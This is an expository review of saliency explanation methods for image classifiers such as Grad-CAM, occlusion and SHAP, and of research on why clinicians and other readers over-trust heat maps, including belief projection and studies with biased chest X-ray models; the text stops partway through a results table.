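# Over-trust in saliency explanations, and the choice among several plausible explanations of one model

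## What saliency explanations are and why reviewers are shown them

A saliency explanation marks the parts of an input that a scoring method rates as important to a machine-learning model's output. For an image, it is usually a heat map, a layer of colour over the picture that runs from red for high scores to blue for low ones. The heat map displays an attribution, which is a list of scores for a single prediction, one for each input feature. When the features are pixels, the attribution is a saliency map. Researchers developed these methods because the models are hard to interpret directly. A convolutional neural network, long the standard kind of image classifier, passes an image through many layers of arithmetic with millions of learned weights, and inspecting those weights does not show in plain terms why an image received a particular label.

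Suppose a hospital runs such a classifier on a patient's chest X-ray. The model outputs "pneumonia" with a probability of 0.9, and next to the label the screen shows the X-ray again with a red glow over the right lung. A corner of the film also shows a small metal marker that radiographers use to tell left from right. If one hospital's films carry a distinctive marker and that hospital treats more pneumonia, the marker predicts the label in the training data even though it is unrelated to the patient's lungs. Such a cue is called a shortcut. The person looking at the screen would like to know whether the 0.9 came from the lung, the marker or both.

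The case is invented but ordinary. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis* (Sruthy and Navamani, 2026) counts CheXNet among the influential early systems. This network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays about as well as radiologists, and it came with class activation maps, the forerunners of the heat maps now most common in medicine.

### How four kinds of method score an image

The gradient method measures how much the output would move if one pixel changed by a tiny amount. Write f(x) for the model's pneumonia score on image x. Then:

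saliency of pixel i = |∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ|

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) start from a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. One backward pass produces the scores for all pixels at once, so the method takes very little compute. They interpret the resulting map as showing which pixels need to change least to move the class score most.

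The map shows only the effect of tiny changes, which can mislead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that a feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero, because the output may have levelled off. If a white patch in the lung has already pushed the pneumonia score as high as it will go, making the patch slightly brighter changes nothing, and the map leaves it dark. The absolute value in the formula also removes the sign, so a red pixel may count for pneumonia or against it.

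Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, computes its scores from the late layers of a convolutional network. These layers hold a stack of small grids, called feature maps, and each grid has high values wherever the image contains some pattern, such as a texture or part of an object. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a grid and averages the results to give that grid a single weight. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence for the class remains. It then stretches the result to the size of the image.

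The stretching makes the map look more precise than it is. In VGG, one of the networks they used, the grid is 14 cells by 14, so on an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block 16 pixels across. The smooth outline of the glow over the lung comes from interpolating between a few of these blocks and does not trace the edge of an infection. Sarpong and Commey describe a later variant, HiResCAM, whose designers dropped the averaging step because it could make the map misrepresent what the prediction depended on.

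Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model at all. Cover a patch of the image, run the model again, and note how far the output falls:

importance of patch p = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

Sliding the patch across the whole image gives a map. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used a grey square to test whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian photographed with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. On the chest X-ray, one would cover the lung, then the marker, and compare how much the probability drops each time. The method can miss redundant evidence. If both lungs show signs of pneumonia and either is enough for the model, covering one hardly changes the output, so each lung looks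 unimportant.

Shapley values deal with this by covering parts in every possible combination. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used it as the basis for SHAP, now a widely used method. Suppose the model outputs 0.1 with lung and marker both covered, 0.5 with only the lung visible, 0.3 with only the marker visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Uncovering the lung first adds 0.4, and uncovering it after the marker adds 0.6. The lung's Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives the marker 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the difference between the outputs with both regions visible and both covered.

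This exact accounting is much of the method's appeal. Occlusion, on the same four numbers, gives the lung 0.6 and the marker 0.4, so two methods can disagree about one prediction even when neither has made an error. Shapley values take a lot of computation because each extra region doubles the number of combinations, and 20 regions already make more than a million. In practice, software groups pixels into regions and estimates the values from a sample of the combinations.

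### What stands in for a missing part

An ordinary classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a method that removes part of an X-ray has to fill the gap with something. This filler is the baseline, the reference value that stands in for a feature the method treats as absent. Zeiler and Fergus used grey. SHAP starts from a base value, the model's average output when nothing about the input is known, and fills the gaps with values that the missing features might have had. The plain gradient has no baseline because it compares the image only with nearly identical versions of it.

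*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) made the choice explicit with a method called integrated gradients. The method adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by the difference between its real and baseline values. For photographs, the paper suggests a black image as the baseline, on which a network's prediction is close to zero.

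Black is a poor baseline for representing missing information in an X-ray, because air also looks black. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which can appear as a missing lung edge or a loss of the usual contrast. When a disease shows up as dark pixels, they barely differ from a black baseline, so the diseased area gets almost no score. The researchers propose using a generative model to produce a healthy version of the same patient's scan as the baseline. Across three medical datasets, this gave more faithful maps than black, blurred or random baselines.

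This remedy can hide shortcuts from anyone looking for them. If the healthy copy keeps the metal marker unchanged, the difference at those pixels is zero, so the formula gives them a score of zero, however much the output depended on the marker. The map looks cleaner partly because it omits whatever the two images share.

### One prediction or the whole model

All four methods, as described here, give local explanations, which concern one output for one patient. A global explanation concerns the model in general. Simonyan and colleagues produced both kinds in the same paper. Besides saliency maps for individual photographs, they generated an artificial picture for each class that made the class score as high as possible. SAGE, another global method, uses Shapley values to estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's performance over a whole dataset.

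The difference between local and global explanations matters in the hospital because even a perfect map for one patient doesn't show what the output depends on for the next. The marker might have no effect on the output for a film with an obvious white patch in the lung, but determine it for a film where the signs are faint. Yet reviewers mostly get local maps. Of the 61 studies covered by the systematic review *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, 49 gave only local explanations and two gave only global ones. A reader of that literature usually has to generalise from single cases to learn how a model behaves overall.

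### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's output depended on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two, and they illustrate the difference with an invented example. Software that answers questions lays a heat map over the words of the text, highlighting random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words convincing, accept those answers, and score better at their task than they would without the map. The map is useful and often plausible, but it is never faithful, because the highlighting has no connection with how the model reached any answer.

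The X-ray equivalent would be a program that highlights whichever lung is whiter without using the classifier. Most radiologists would find little to object to in its pictures. A faithful map can also look absurd. If the pneumonia score really came from the metal marker, the faithful map would show a red spot in the corner of the film and nothing over the chest.

Asking people whether a map looks right therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Studies still collect these judgements. *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray classifier, reports that clinicians gave 100 of its Grad-CAM maps a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, and noted visible attention to artefacts in 9% of them. All 100 came from films that the model had classified correctly, where sensible-looking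 maps were most likely, so the score is evidence only about plausibility in those cases.

Measuring faithfulness is harder, because nobody has a record of the model's actual reasons to compare a map with. Researchers rely on indirect tests instead. According to the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to another. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose judging faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks and kinds of input, rather than as a yes-or-no question, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

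### Who looks at the maps, and what they hope to learn

The best counts of how often people see these pictures come from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of imaging models. Attribution methods appeared in 37 of them, and Grad-CAM alone in 20. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) found 305 studies in radiological cancer imaging that explained a model after training it, 163 of them with visual maps. Both reviews selected only papers that included an explanation. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* drew on a wider set of studies and reports an explanation method of any kind in only 40 of 213. Heat maps are therefore the usual form of explanation in this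 research, but many medical models come with no explanation.

A clinician with a patient waiting wants to know whether to accept a model's output. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists reviewed 912 CT images alongside Grad-CAM maps. They commented on whether the marked regions matched significant tumour areas, whether the map missed any worrying region, and whether it highlighted anything irrelevant. For each question, they had to compare the map with their own reading of the scan. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that explanations let physicians check a prediction against medical knowledge and catch a model that is "right for the wrong reason".

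Developers care less about the single patient than about whether the model uses a shortcut, because they want to repair the training data before anyone relies on the model. Selvaraju and colleagues list finding failure modes and exposing dataset bias among the purposes of Grad-CAM. They expected the purpose of explanations to change as models improved. Explanations help researchers find faults in a weak model, and they should help users set the right level of trust in one that performs about as well as people. A model much stronger than people might use explanations to teach them. A developer with the pneumonia classifier would want maps from hundreds of films, sorted by hospital, and would welcome a bad map because it could reveal a shortcut.

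Auditors and regulators want to know whether a system meets a rule, such as a requirement that users be able to interpret its output. A heat map is easy to present as proof of compliance, and Fotopoulos and colleagues worry that without proper validation, explainability becomes a "checkbox" feature. An auditor who must certify that a classifier does not rely on hospital markers needs evidence about the model in general, which a single heat map cannot give even if it highlights the right region.

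Explanations also matter to the people a decision affects, who may never see the map themselves. A patient may want to know the grounds for a diagnosis before agreeing to treatment, and a defendant may want to contest a risk score. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that someone will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge believes is the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. A defendant who contested the score would be arguing against reasons that played no part in it.

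## How a reviewer turns a heat map into a belief about the model

Suppose the heat map on the pneumonia film is faithful, and the red region did produce most of the 0.9. That region may be as large as a palm. It contains ribs, blood vessels, perhaps a cloudy patch of infection, and the grain that the X-ray machine leaves across the film. The map scores only the location, so it doesn't show which of these things moved the output or why it counted towards pneumonia. A radiologist who thinks "it found the infection" has taken the location from the map and inferred the rest from medical training.

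A heat map shows a location, and a person has to decide what it means. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) call this the interpretability gap in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used themselves, and this is easy to assume because almost any highlighted region contains something a specialist would consider relevant. The paper attributes this assumption to confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes.

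*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) works through the same problem with a picture of a mole. The map marks the lower left of the lesion. The dermatologist finds a feature there that suggests melanoma and concludes that the model based its diagnosis on it, although the map showed only where to look. If the lower left also contains a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, the dermatologist cannot tell which of them affected the diagnosis. If it contains nothing of diagnostic interest, the map gives no clue to the basis of the decision. The dermatologist is likely to notice that something is missing only in this last case.

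Developers make the same inference in published papers. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that Grad-CAM maps highlighted nuclei, granules and cytoplasm, and calls this "a reassuring fact that builds trust in the system's reasoning process". The maps are evidence against one kind of fault, since a network that relied on debris at the edge of the slide should have produced different ones. But they are weak evidence about reasoning, because a white blood cell consists of little besides nucleus, granules and cytoplasm, and any network that used the cell would have produced similar maps. *Deep Learning Multi-Modal Melanoma Detection* draws a bigger conclusion from maps of only one benign and one malignant lesion. It concludes that its best model focuses mainly on the border, as a dermatologist would, and considers the model more reliable for that reason.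 But the border is also where colour and brightness change most sharply, and a network could respond to that change without assessing the shape of the outline.

### The charge of ersatz understanding

A related objection, made by Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, applies to nearly every explanation that software produces after the fact. Usually, a complex model makes the prediction, and a simpler algorithm approximates that model and supplies the terms of the explanation. The approximation cannot be perfect, or the complex model would be unnecessary, and the reasons it yields need not be the reasons behind the prediction. Users come away believing that they understand the model better than they do, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". They also warn that people work explanations into misleading stories, and they point to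 the long history of medical practices that doctors adopted and later found not to work.

This charge fits some saliency maps better than others. Gradient and occlusion maps come from the classifier itself, not from a second model, and occlusion directly tests the causal effect of hiding part of the image. When either kind of map marks the right location, any false impression arises later, as the reader decides what that location means. The interpretability gap is therefore the stronger of the two objections to heat maps. *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) later restated the broader charge, arguing that current methods cannot make a model's actual reasons transparent.

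As an exception, Babic and colleagues allow researchers to use rough explanations to generate hypotheses, provided they go on to test them. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* builds a framework on the same idea, in which the map is evidence and any claim about how the model used the marked region is an interpretation that ought to be testable. Many published interpretations fail that standard. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which surveyed the use of saliency maps for game-playing agents, quotes a paper's claim that an agent had noticed a diver, misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. It is unclear what experiment could show that the network had not "misunderstood" the diver. The radiologist's "it found the infection" is easier to test, because one could edit the cloudy patch out of the film, leave the ribs and vessels alone, and see whether the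 score falls.

### What readers saw in the marked areas

If readers fill the gap from their own knowledge, different readers may fill it differently. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* with 36 radiologists at a conference, who had 11.5 years of experience on average. They used ten benign and ten malignant lung-screening CT scans, and an AI tool had misclassified five of the 20. For each scan, the radiologists saw one slice with its occlusion map, drew rectangles around the areas they considered important, and described the contents in ordinary reporting terms. The researchers grouped the 1,009 annotations into 41 areas. Everyone who annotated an area agreed on its main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", in only five of the 41 (12%).

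Unanimity is a strict standard, because each area received about 25 annotations on average and a single dissenter broke the agreement. Average agreement was much higher. For malignant scans, it was 70% when the tool had classified them correctly and 50% when it had missed them. For benign scans, the figures were 72% and 66%. On a typical area, then, most radiologists named the same structure and a sizeable minority named another. A radiologist who read an area as "vessel" would form a different belief about what the tool had relied on than a colleague who read the same area as "nodule".

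It is hard to know how much of the disagreement came from the map, because nobody described the scans without one, and a single slice hides the depth that helps a radiologist tell a vessel from a nodule. The radiologists also knew the tool's decision, which may have influenced their descriptions. On benign scans that the tool had called malignant, most of them labelled the marked areas as nodules, and a few terms that suggest cancer appeared more often than on the benign scans it got right, though the misclassified scans may simply have looked more suspicious. The radiologists still used terms that suggest cancer on malignant scans that the tool had called benign, so they were not just following its decision.

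Reviewers rely on their own knowledge to decide what a highlighted area means, and this is easier to see when they have little relevant knowledge. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, a network predicted patients' sex from electrocardiograms, which physicians do not normally use for that purpose. Two physicians reviewed a sample of the heat maps, all from correct predictions, and neither could find a waveform feature that consistently matched the highlighted areas. The highlighting was no less specific than on a chest X-ray, but the physicians could not use their expertise to interpret it.

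*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested saliency maps on pictures with captions written into them, using models for which it was known whether the picture or the caption mattered more. Online workers looked at the maps and rated the importance of each on a ten-point scale. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For images of cabs, the picture mattered more, but people looking at the maps for one model thought the caption did. The maps were probably partly at fault, since whenever one of the two saliency methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

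### A formula for how people read a map

The claim that readers substitute their own reasoning for the model's is plausible, and *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) states it as a formula that can be tested against data. The paper draws on research into how people predict one another. People who know nothing specific about someone else's beliefs or preferences tend to assume these resemble their own, and there is evidence that people also treat computers as social agents. Yang and colleagues propose that people do the same with a classifier. The term for this is belief projection, which means assuming, without evidence, that another agent or a model judges as you would.

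In their theory the reader sees an image and a saliency map, and has to guess which label the model chose. Before looking at the map, the reader expects the label they would have picked. Then, for each possible label, they compare the map with the one they would have drawn to justify that label. A close match makes the label more believable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, combines the two:

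P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) · P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) · P(c′ | x)

Here x is the image, e is the map and c is a label. The prior, P(c | x), is the reader's belief, before seeing the map, that the model chose c. The likelihood, p(e | c, x), measures how well the reader thinks the map fits that label. The sum in the denominator runs over all the available labels and makes the resulting beliefs add up to one.

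The likelihood depends on similarity:

p(e | c, x) = λ · exp(−λ(1 − s))

The number s measures how closely the map matches the drawing for label c. It is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two pictures, scaled so that 1 means an identical pattern and 0 means no overlap. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who argued in 1987 that the tendency to treat one stimulus like another falls off roughly exponentially as the two become less alike. The rate λ sets how fast it falls, and is the only number Yang and colleagues had to fit to their data.

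With two labels the formula simplifies, because the λ in front cancels:

odds after the map = odds before the map × exp(λ(s₁ − s₂))

In an invented example, a photograph shows a Pomeranian next to a tennis ball, and a reader is 70% sure that the model answered "pomeranian". The map mostly highlights the dog, so its similarity is 0.8 to the outline the reader would have drawn for the dog and 0.4 to the one for the ball. The reader's initial odds are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. With λ = 2, the 0.4 difference in similarity multiplies them by exp(2 × 0.4), about 2.23, which gives odds of 5.2 and a probability of about 0.84. If the similarities are swapped, so that the map mostly highlights the ball, the odds are divided by the same factor and fall to 1.05, a probability of about 0.51. The reader ends up near even odds, even though the map clearly favors the ball, because its effect only offsets their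 initial belief in "pomeranian".

A map that highlights a watermark in the corner changes the reader's estimate even less. It resembles neither drawing, so s₁ − s₂ is close to zero and, under the formula, the estimate stays at 0.7. This is rather alarming, because a faithful map of a model that relies on a shortcut would also highlight something irrelevant. Real readers would presumably find such a map suspicious, but the theory covers only which label they guess, not whether they conclude that the model is using something absurd.

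Projection enters this account through the prior and, less obviously, through the likelihood. Under Bayes' rule, the likelihood should be the probability that this saliency method produces this map when this model answers c. The theory's reader instead uses the probability that they themselves would have produced the map. Such a reader can carry out each step of the update correctly and still be reasoning about themselves instead of the model.

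### The experiment with 89 photographs

To test the formula, Yang and colleagues chose 89 photographs so that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, got 30 right and 59 wrong. Each trial offered the true label and a wrong one. The wrong label was the classifier's answer if it had made a mistake, and otherwise a label it easily confused with the true one. A control group of 41 people guessed the classifier's answer from the photograph alone, and another 46 people also saw a saliency map. Separate groups supplied the drawings, 65 people for the true labels and 72 for the wrong ones.

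Without maps, people guessed that the classifier had given the true label in 73% of trials. It had done so on about a third of the images. The regression results show where the maps helped:

| Share of guesses that matched the classifier's answer | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 86% | 33% |
| Photograph and saliency map | 83% | 47% |

Maps helped people spot the classifier's mistakes but made their predictions slightly less accurate when it was right. The theory explains both effects. When a classifier is wrong, it has often relied on a region that people would not have marked for the true label, so the map leads them away from their first guess. Sometimes the classifier relies on an odd region and is still right, and then the map misleads them. On 33 of the 89 images, people predicted the classifier less accurately with the map than without it. Even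 where maps helped most, people's accuracy was 47%, slightly worse than choosing between the two labels at random.

The formula reproduced this pattern without any information about which answers were mistakes. Across the images, the accuracy it predicted for people who saw maps correlated with their observed accuracy at 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match in rank order. This is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because Yang and colleagues had not planned the analysis in advance and report no matching correlation for the prior alone. The prior would probably do well too, since people find the classifier easy to predict when it is right and hard to predict when it is wrong, with or without a map. Whether the classifier is right and whether a map is shown already account for 65% of the variation in accuracy, and a formula that ignored the maps would capture much of that.

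The better evidence comes from comparisons that they did register beforehand. They tested the full formula against weaker versions by predicting each image from the other 88 and measuring the squared error. Leaving out the map raised the error by 0.014, while replacing the similarity measure with a cruder sum of pixel differences raised it by only 0.005. So comparing the map with people's drawings improved the predictions, and most of the improvement remained with the cruder measure. A version in which belief did not rise steadily with similarity raised the error by 0.015, about as much as leaving out the map.

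The drawings are weaker evidence. People who drew for the wrong labels marked the regions they believed "the robot" had attended to, while those who drew for the true labels were simply told to enclose the object. An outline of a toaster does not quite explain why someone would call it a toaster. Mainly to remove careless work, the researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true labels, because their drawings strayed too far from the average. The original cut-off would have excluded even more people, and the results held under both. But the procedure favours people who draw close to the consensus, and where individuals really do disagree, as the radiologists did over the lung scans, an average drawing may not represent any one person's view.

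### "It thinks like me" or "it is accurate"

The 73% figure is the paper's main evidence for projection, but it has another explanation. The photographs were easy for people to identify. Someone who can identify a photograph will choose the true label whether they assume that the classifier sees things as they do or that commercial image software is usually right.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, comes close to separating projection from trust in the classifier's accuracy. People who saw no explanations predicted the classifier's correct classifications better than its mistakes, and the difference grew with their familiarity with the categories. This fits projection well, since people have firmer opinions to project about things they know. It also fits trust in the classifier, since people who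 expect it to be accurate have only their own knowledge to work out what the accurate answer is.

*HIVE* (2021), a method for testing visual explanations on people, used photographs of birds with the species names removed, so participants could not rely on what they knew about the species. They saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Participants had hardly any answer of their own to project, but they still believed the model, which suggests that their trust came partly from a general expectation that the model would be accurate. However, the study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the maps produced that belief or participants already held it.

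The other solution is to use a task with no obviously correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) had people predict the choices that the language model GPT-4o would make when instructed to act for a human user. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose. This result is harder to explain by people's faith in the model's accuracy. But it may not show projection either, because people might reasonably expect an assistant acting for a human to choose as humans do. The study also compared predictions with the average person's choices, whereas projection in the strict sense means expecting the model to choose as you would yourself.

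*Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a small study by the three researchers behind the theory and a colleague, provides evidence on individuals and on medicine. The researchers asked seven radiology residents and a medical student whether an X-ray showed a pneumothorax, and then what an AI system had concluded about the same X-ray. Participants predicted the system's answer correctly on six trials out of eight. When the system had answered "pneumothorax", their predictions leaned towards their own diagnosis, by about 0.37 of a point for every point on a 100-point scale. When it had answered "absent", their own diagnosis made no difference to their predictions. So participants still projected their own diagnosis onto the system in some cases despite the explanations, but not in all.

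These were favourable conditions. Participants studied four worked examples on every trial and received feedback after every prediction. The saliency map was also unusual because it showed the system's own probability of a collapsed lung at each pixel. The system computed its final answer from those probabilities, so a bright map almost revealed the answer. A Grad-CAM map on an ordinary classifier reveals much less about the answer. The 2022 experiment comes closer to that situation, but it did not use clinicians.

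### Other accounts of the reader

There seems to be no direct replication of the 89-photograph experiment, but other researchers have studied steps that its formula skips, including perception. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) tested explanations that mark which words mattered to a language model. It found that irrelevant properties, such as a word's length, changed how important people thought the word was, even though the display stated its importance explicitly. The researchers list projection as one source of distortion, along with visual effects and changes as people gain practice. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) examines the same problem for images, looking at how features of the map and the design of the display affect whether people judge that a map captures an object. Yang and colleagues compute similarity from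 the pixel values, so if a bright colour scale makes a faint region look important, the map that readers compare with their own drawing differs from the one in the formula.

The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reports the familiar inference that an AI must be right if its map highlights informative areas. It also reports that people reason from the outcome back to the map, tending to regard the features a model used as relevant when its prediction was correct and irrelevant when it was wrong. A reader who knows whether the prediction was correct can make sense of almost any map this way.

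More recent cognitive models allow for a wider range of methods that people might use to read an explanation. *CoAX* (2026) studies the strategies people use when they predict an AI's answers from its explanations, then simulates their decisions from those strategies. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares rule-based explanations with weight-based ones and adds a harder task, in which people must change one attribute of a case to change the AI's answer. That task would suit heat maps, because a person can guess "pneumonia" correctly by projecting, but needs some idea of what the model responds to in order to say which change to the film would turn the answer into "healthy". Both papers work with lists of attributes, so it is unclear how far their strategies apply to images.

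### From guessing the output to trusting the reasons

In the hospital, the radiologist can already see the model's output of 0.9 and wants to know whether to believe it. The theory does not address that question directly. Extending it takes a further inference, that readers who see a map like the one they would have drawn conclude that the model reached its output for the same reasons they would have. This seems likely, but that conclusion is much harder to check than a guess about the label, which can be compared with the model's output. If the model had instead responded to the texture of the film in the same place, the map would look the same, and the radiologist would still believe that the model had "found the infection."

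Some direct evidence comes from *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), in which the researchers describe inspecting saliency maps over text before their study and rating a map highly whenever it highlighted the words they would have highlighted themselves. They call this "explanation confirmation bias" and suspect it in their participants, who appeared to share a sense of which words should be highlighted. Borra and colleagues similarly worry that in cancer imaging, maps that match clinical intuition can create an "illusion of interpretability" around a fragile model.

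In a second part of their study, Folke and colleagues tested the radiology residents' trust in the system by showing them its answer and map and asking whether they would certify it for similar images. The residents certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. In 16 of those 25 mistaken certifications, they said the system had the correct answer, so they had misread the film in the same way. Their decisions depended mostly on whether they agreed with the diagnosis, though in a few cases a participant refused to certify the system because the map highlighted the wrong place. The map could not help them catch errors they shared with the system.

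Chanda and colleagues tested the link between similarity and trust on a larger scale, with 116 clinicians and a system built to close the interpretability gap. The system first predicts features that dermatologists themselves use, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two features typical of it. It shows the clinician the names and locations of these features. Chanda and colleagues offer this design as a reply to Ghassemi and colleagues, who would rather rely on thorough validation than on explanations. They argue that clinicians need both validation and a way to understand individual decisions. The design narrows the gap because the named features are a step in the computation. But a gap remains at the earlier step, because a clinician who knows that the system detected "grey patterns" in one corner of a mole still can't tell what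 in the pixels it took for a grey pattern.

Before seeing any AI output, the clinicians had chosen features from the same list to justify their own diagnoses, so the researchers could measure how far the two explanations overlapped. Among images where clinician and system agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.087, close to zero. For melanoma it was 0.23. For harmless moles it was −0.1, so more overlap went with slightly less trust. The researchers suggest that this was because the system kept labelling such moles as "melanoma simulators", a description many clinicians rejected. Resemblance to the clinician's own reasoning seems to matter somewhat in the melanoma cases. Trust differed much more depending on whether clinicians agreed with the diagnosis itself. They gave the system an average trust score of 7.55 out of 10 when they agreed with its answer and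 4.8 when they did not.

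## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Trust scores like those from the melanoma experiment measure how clinicians feel about a system, but correct diagnoses matter more to patients. To test whether a saliency map improves diagnosis, researchers need to give clinicians the same AI advice with and without the map and compare their diagnoses. Some of the advice must be wrong, because a map that only makes clinicians agree with the model more often will look helpful when the model is right.

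Clinicians over-rely on a model when they follow its advice even though it is wrong. They over-trust an explanation when they believe that the saliency map shows a sound reason for the model's output and it doesn't. Either error can occur without the other. A radiologist may accept an incorrect finding of pneumonia without looking at the map, or misread the map completely and still get the diagnosis right because the model did. Most experiments measure only over-reliance, which shows up in the diagnosis. To measure over-trust, researchers would have to ask clinicians what they think the model relied on, or swap the map while keeping the advice the same.

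### A biased model with revealing maps

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a case in which a heat map ought to help. In their experiment, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states reviewed case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. Six more cases included a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps as well.

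One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one of its heat maps, which highlights the collarbones, chest bones and spine. The researchers had trained the model to predict age, and low bone density is a sign of age. The map therefore seems to have been faithful to the model, though it made no medical sense.

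The table gives the change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Most of the harm came from the biased advice, and the maps did little to undo it. With the biased model, clinicians who saw the maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have made performance slightly worse or recovered more than half of the loss, but they are unlikely to have recovered all of it.

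MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that accuracy fell mainly because clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have (lower specificity). Jabbour told the outlet that the team thought the faults in the maps were obvious and had expected participants to notice them and stop relying on the predictions.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers compare a map with the one they would have drawn. No clinician would justify "pneumonia" by marking the collarbones, so clinicians who made this comparison should have doubted the advice. The formula from Yang and colleagues predicts instead that such a map leaves the reader's belief unchanged, which is roughly what happened. But the formula describes how readers guess a hidden output, and these clinicians could see the output on the screen.

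A simpler possibility is that clinicians hardly looked at the maps, or dismissed the colour over the bones as noise. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024) in which physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. Jabbour's experiment can't show which explanation is right because it recorded diagnoses, not what clinicians thought the maps meant. It shows that clinicians relied too much on the AI's advice, but if they ignored the maps, over-trust in the maps played no part.

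The participants were also fairly young, with a median age of 34, and took part through a web survey. They made treatment decisions in hospitals but were not radiologists, who might have found the maps easier to interpret.

### Explanations drawn by radiologists

An experiment led from Johns Hopkins University, published in *Radiology* in 2024, used explanations designed to look sensible. The 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, most of them still in training. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a fictitious AI tool called "ChestAId". A panel of radiologists had prepared the advice for an earlier study, and three radiologists made the explanations by hand. For each participant, the advice was correct in six randomly chosen cases and wrong in the other two.

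Some physicians saw a labelled box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The researchers call this a local explanation. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, with a note saying that the tool had found the patient's image similar to it. The researchers call this a global explanation, although it accompanied a single case. Accuracy and the average time spent on the advice came out as follows:

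| | Labelled box | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 92.8%, 19.0 seconds | 85.3%, 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong advice | 23.6%, 19.6 seconds | 26.1%, 23.5 seconds |

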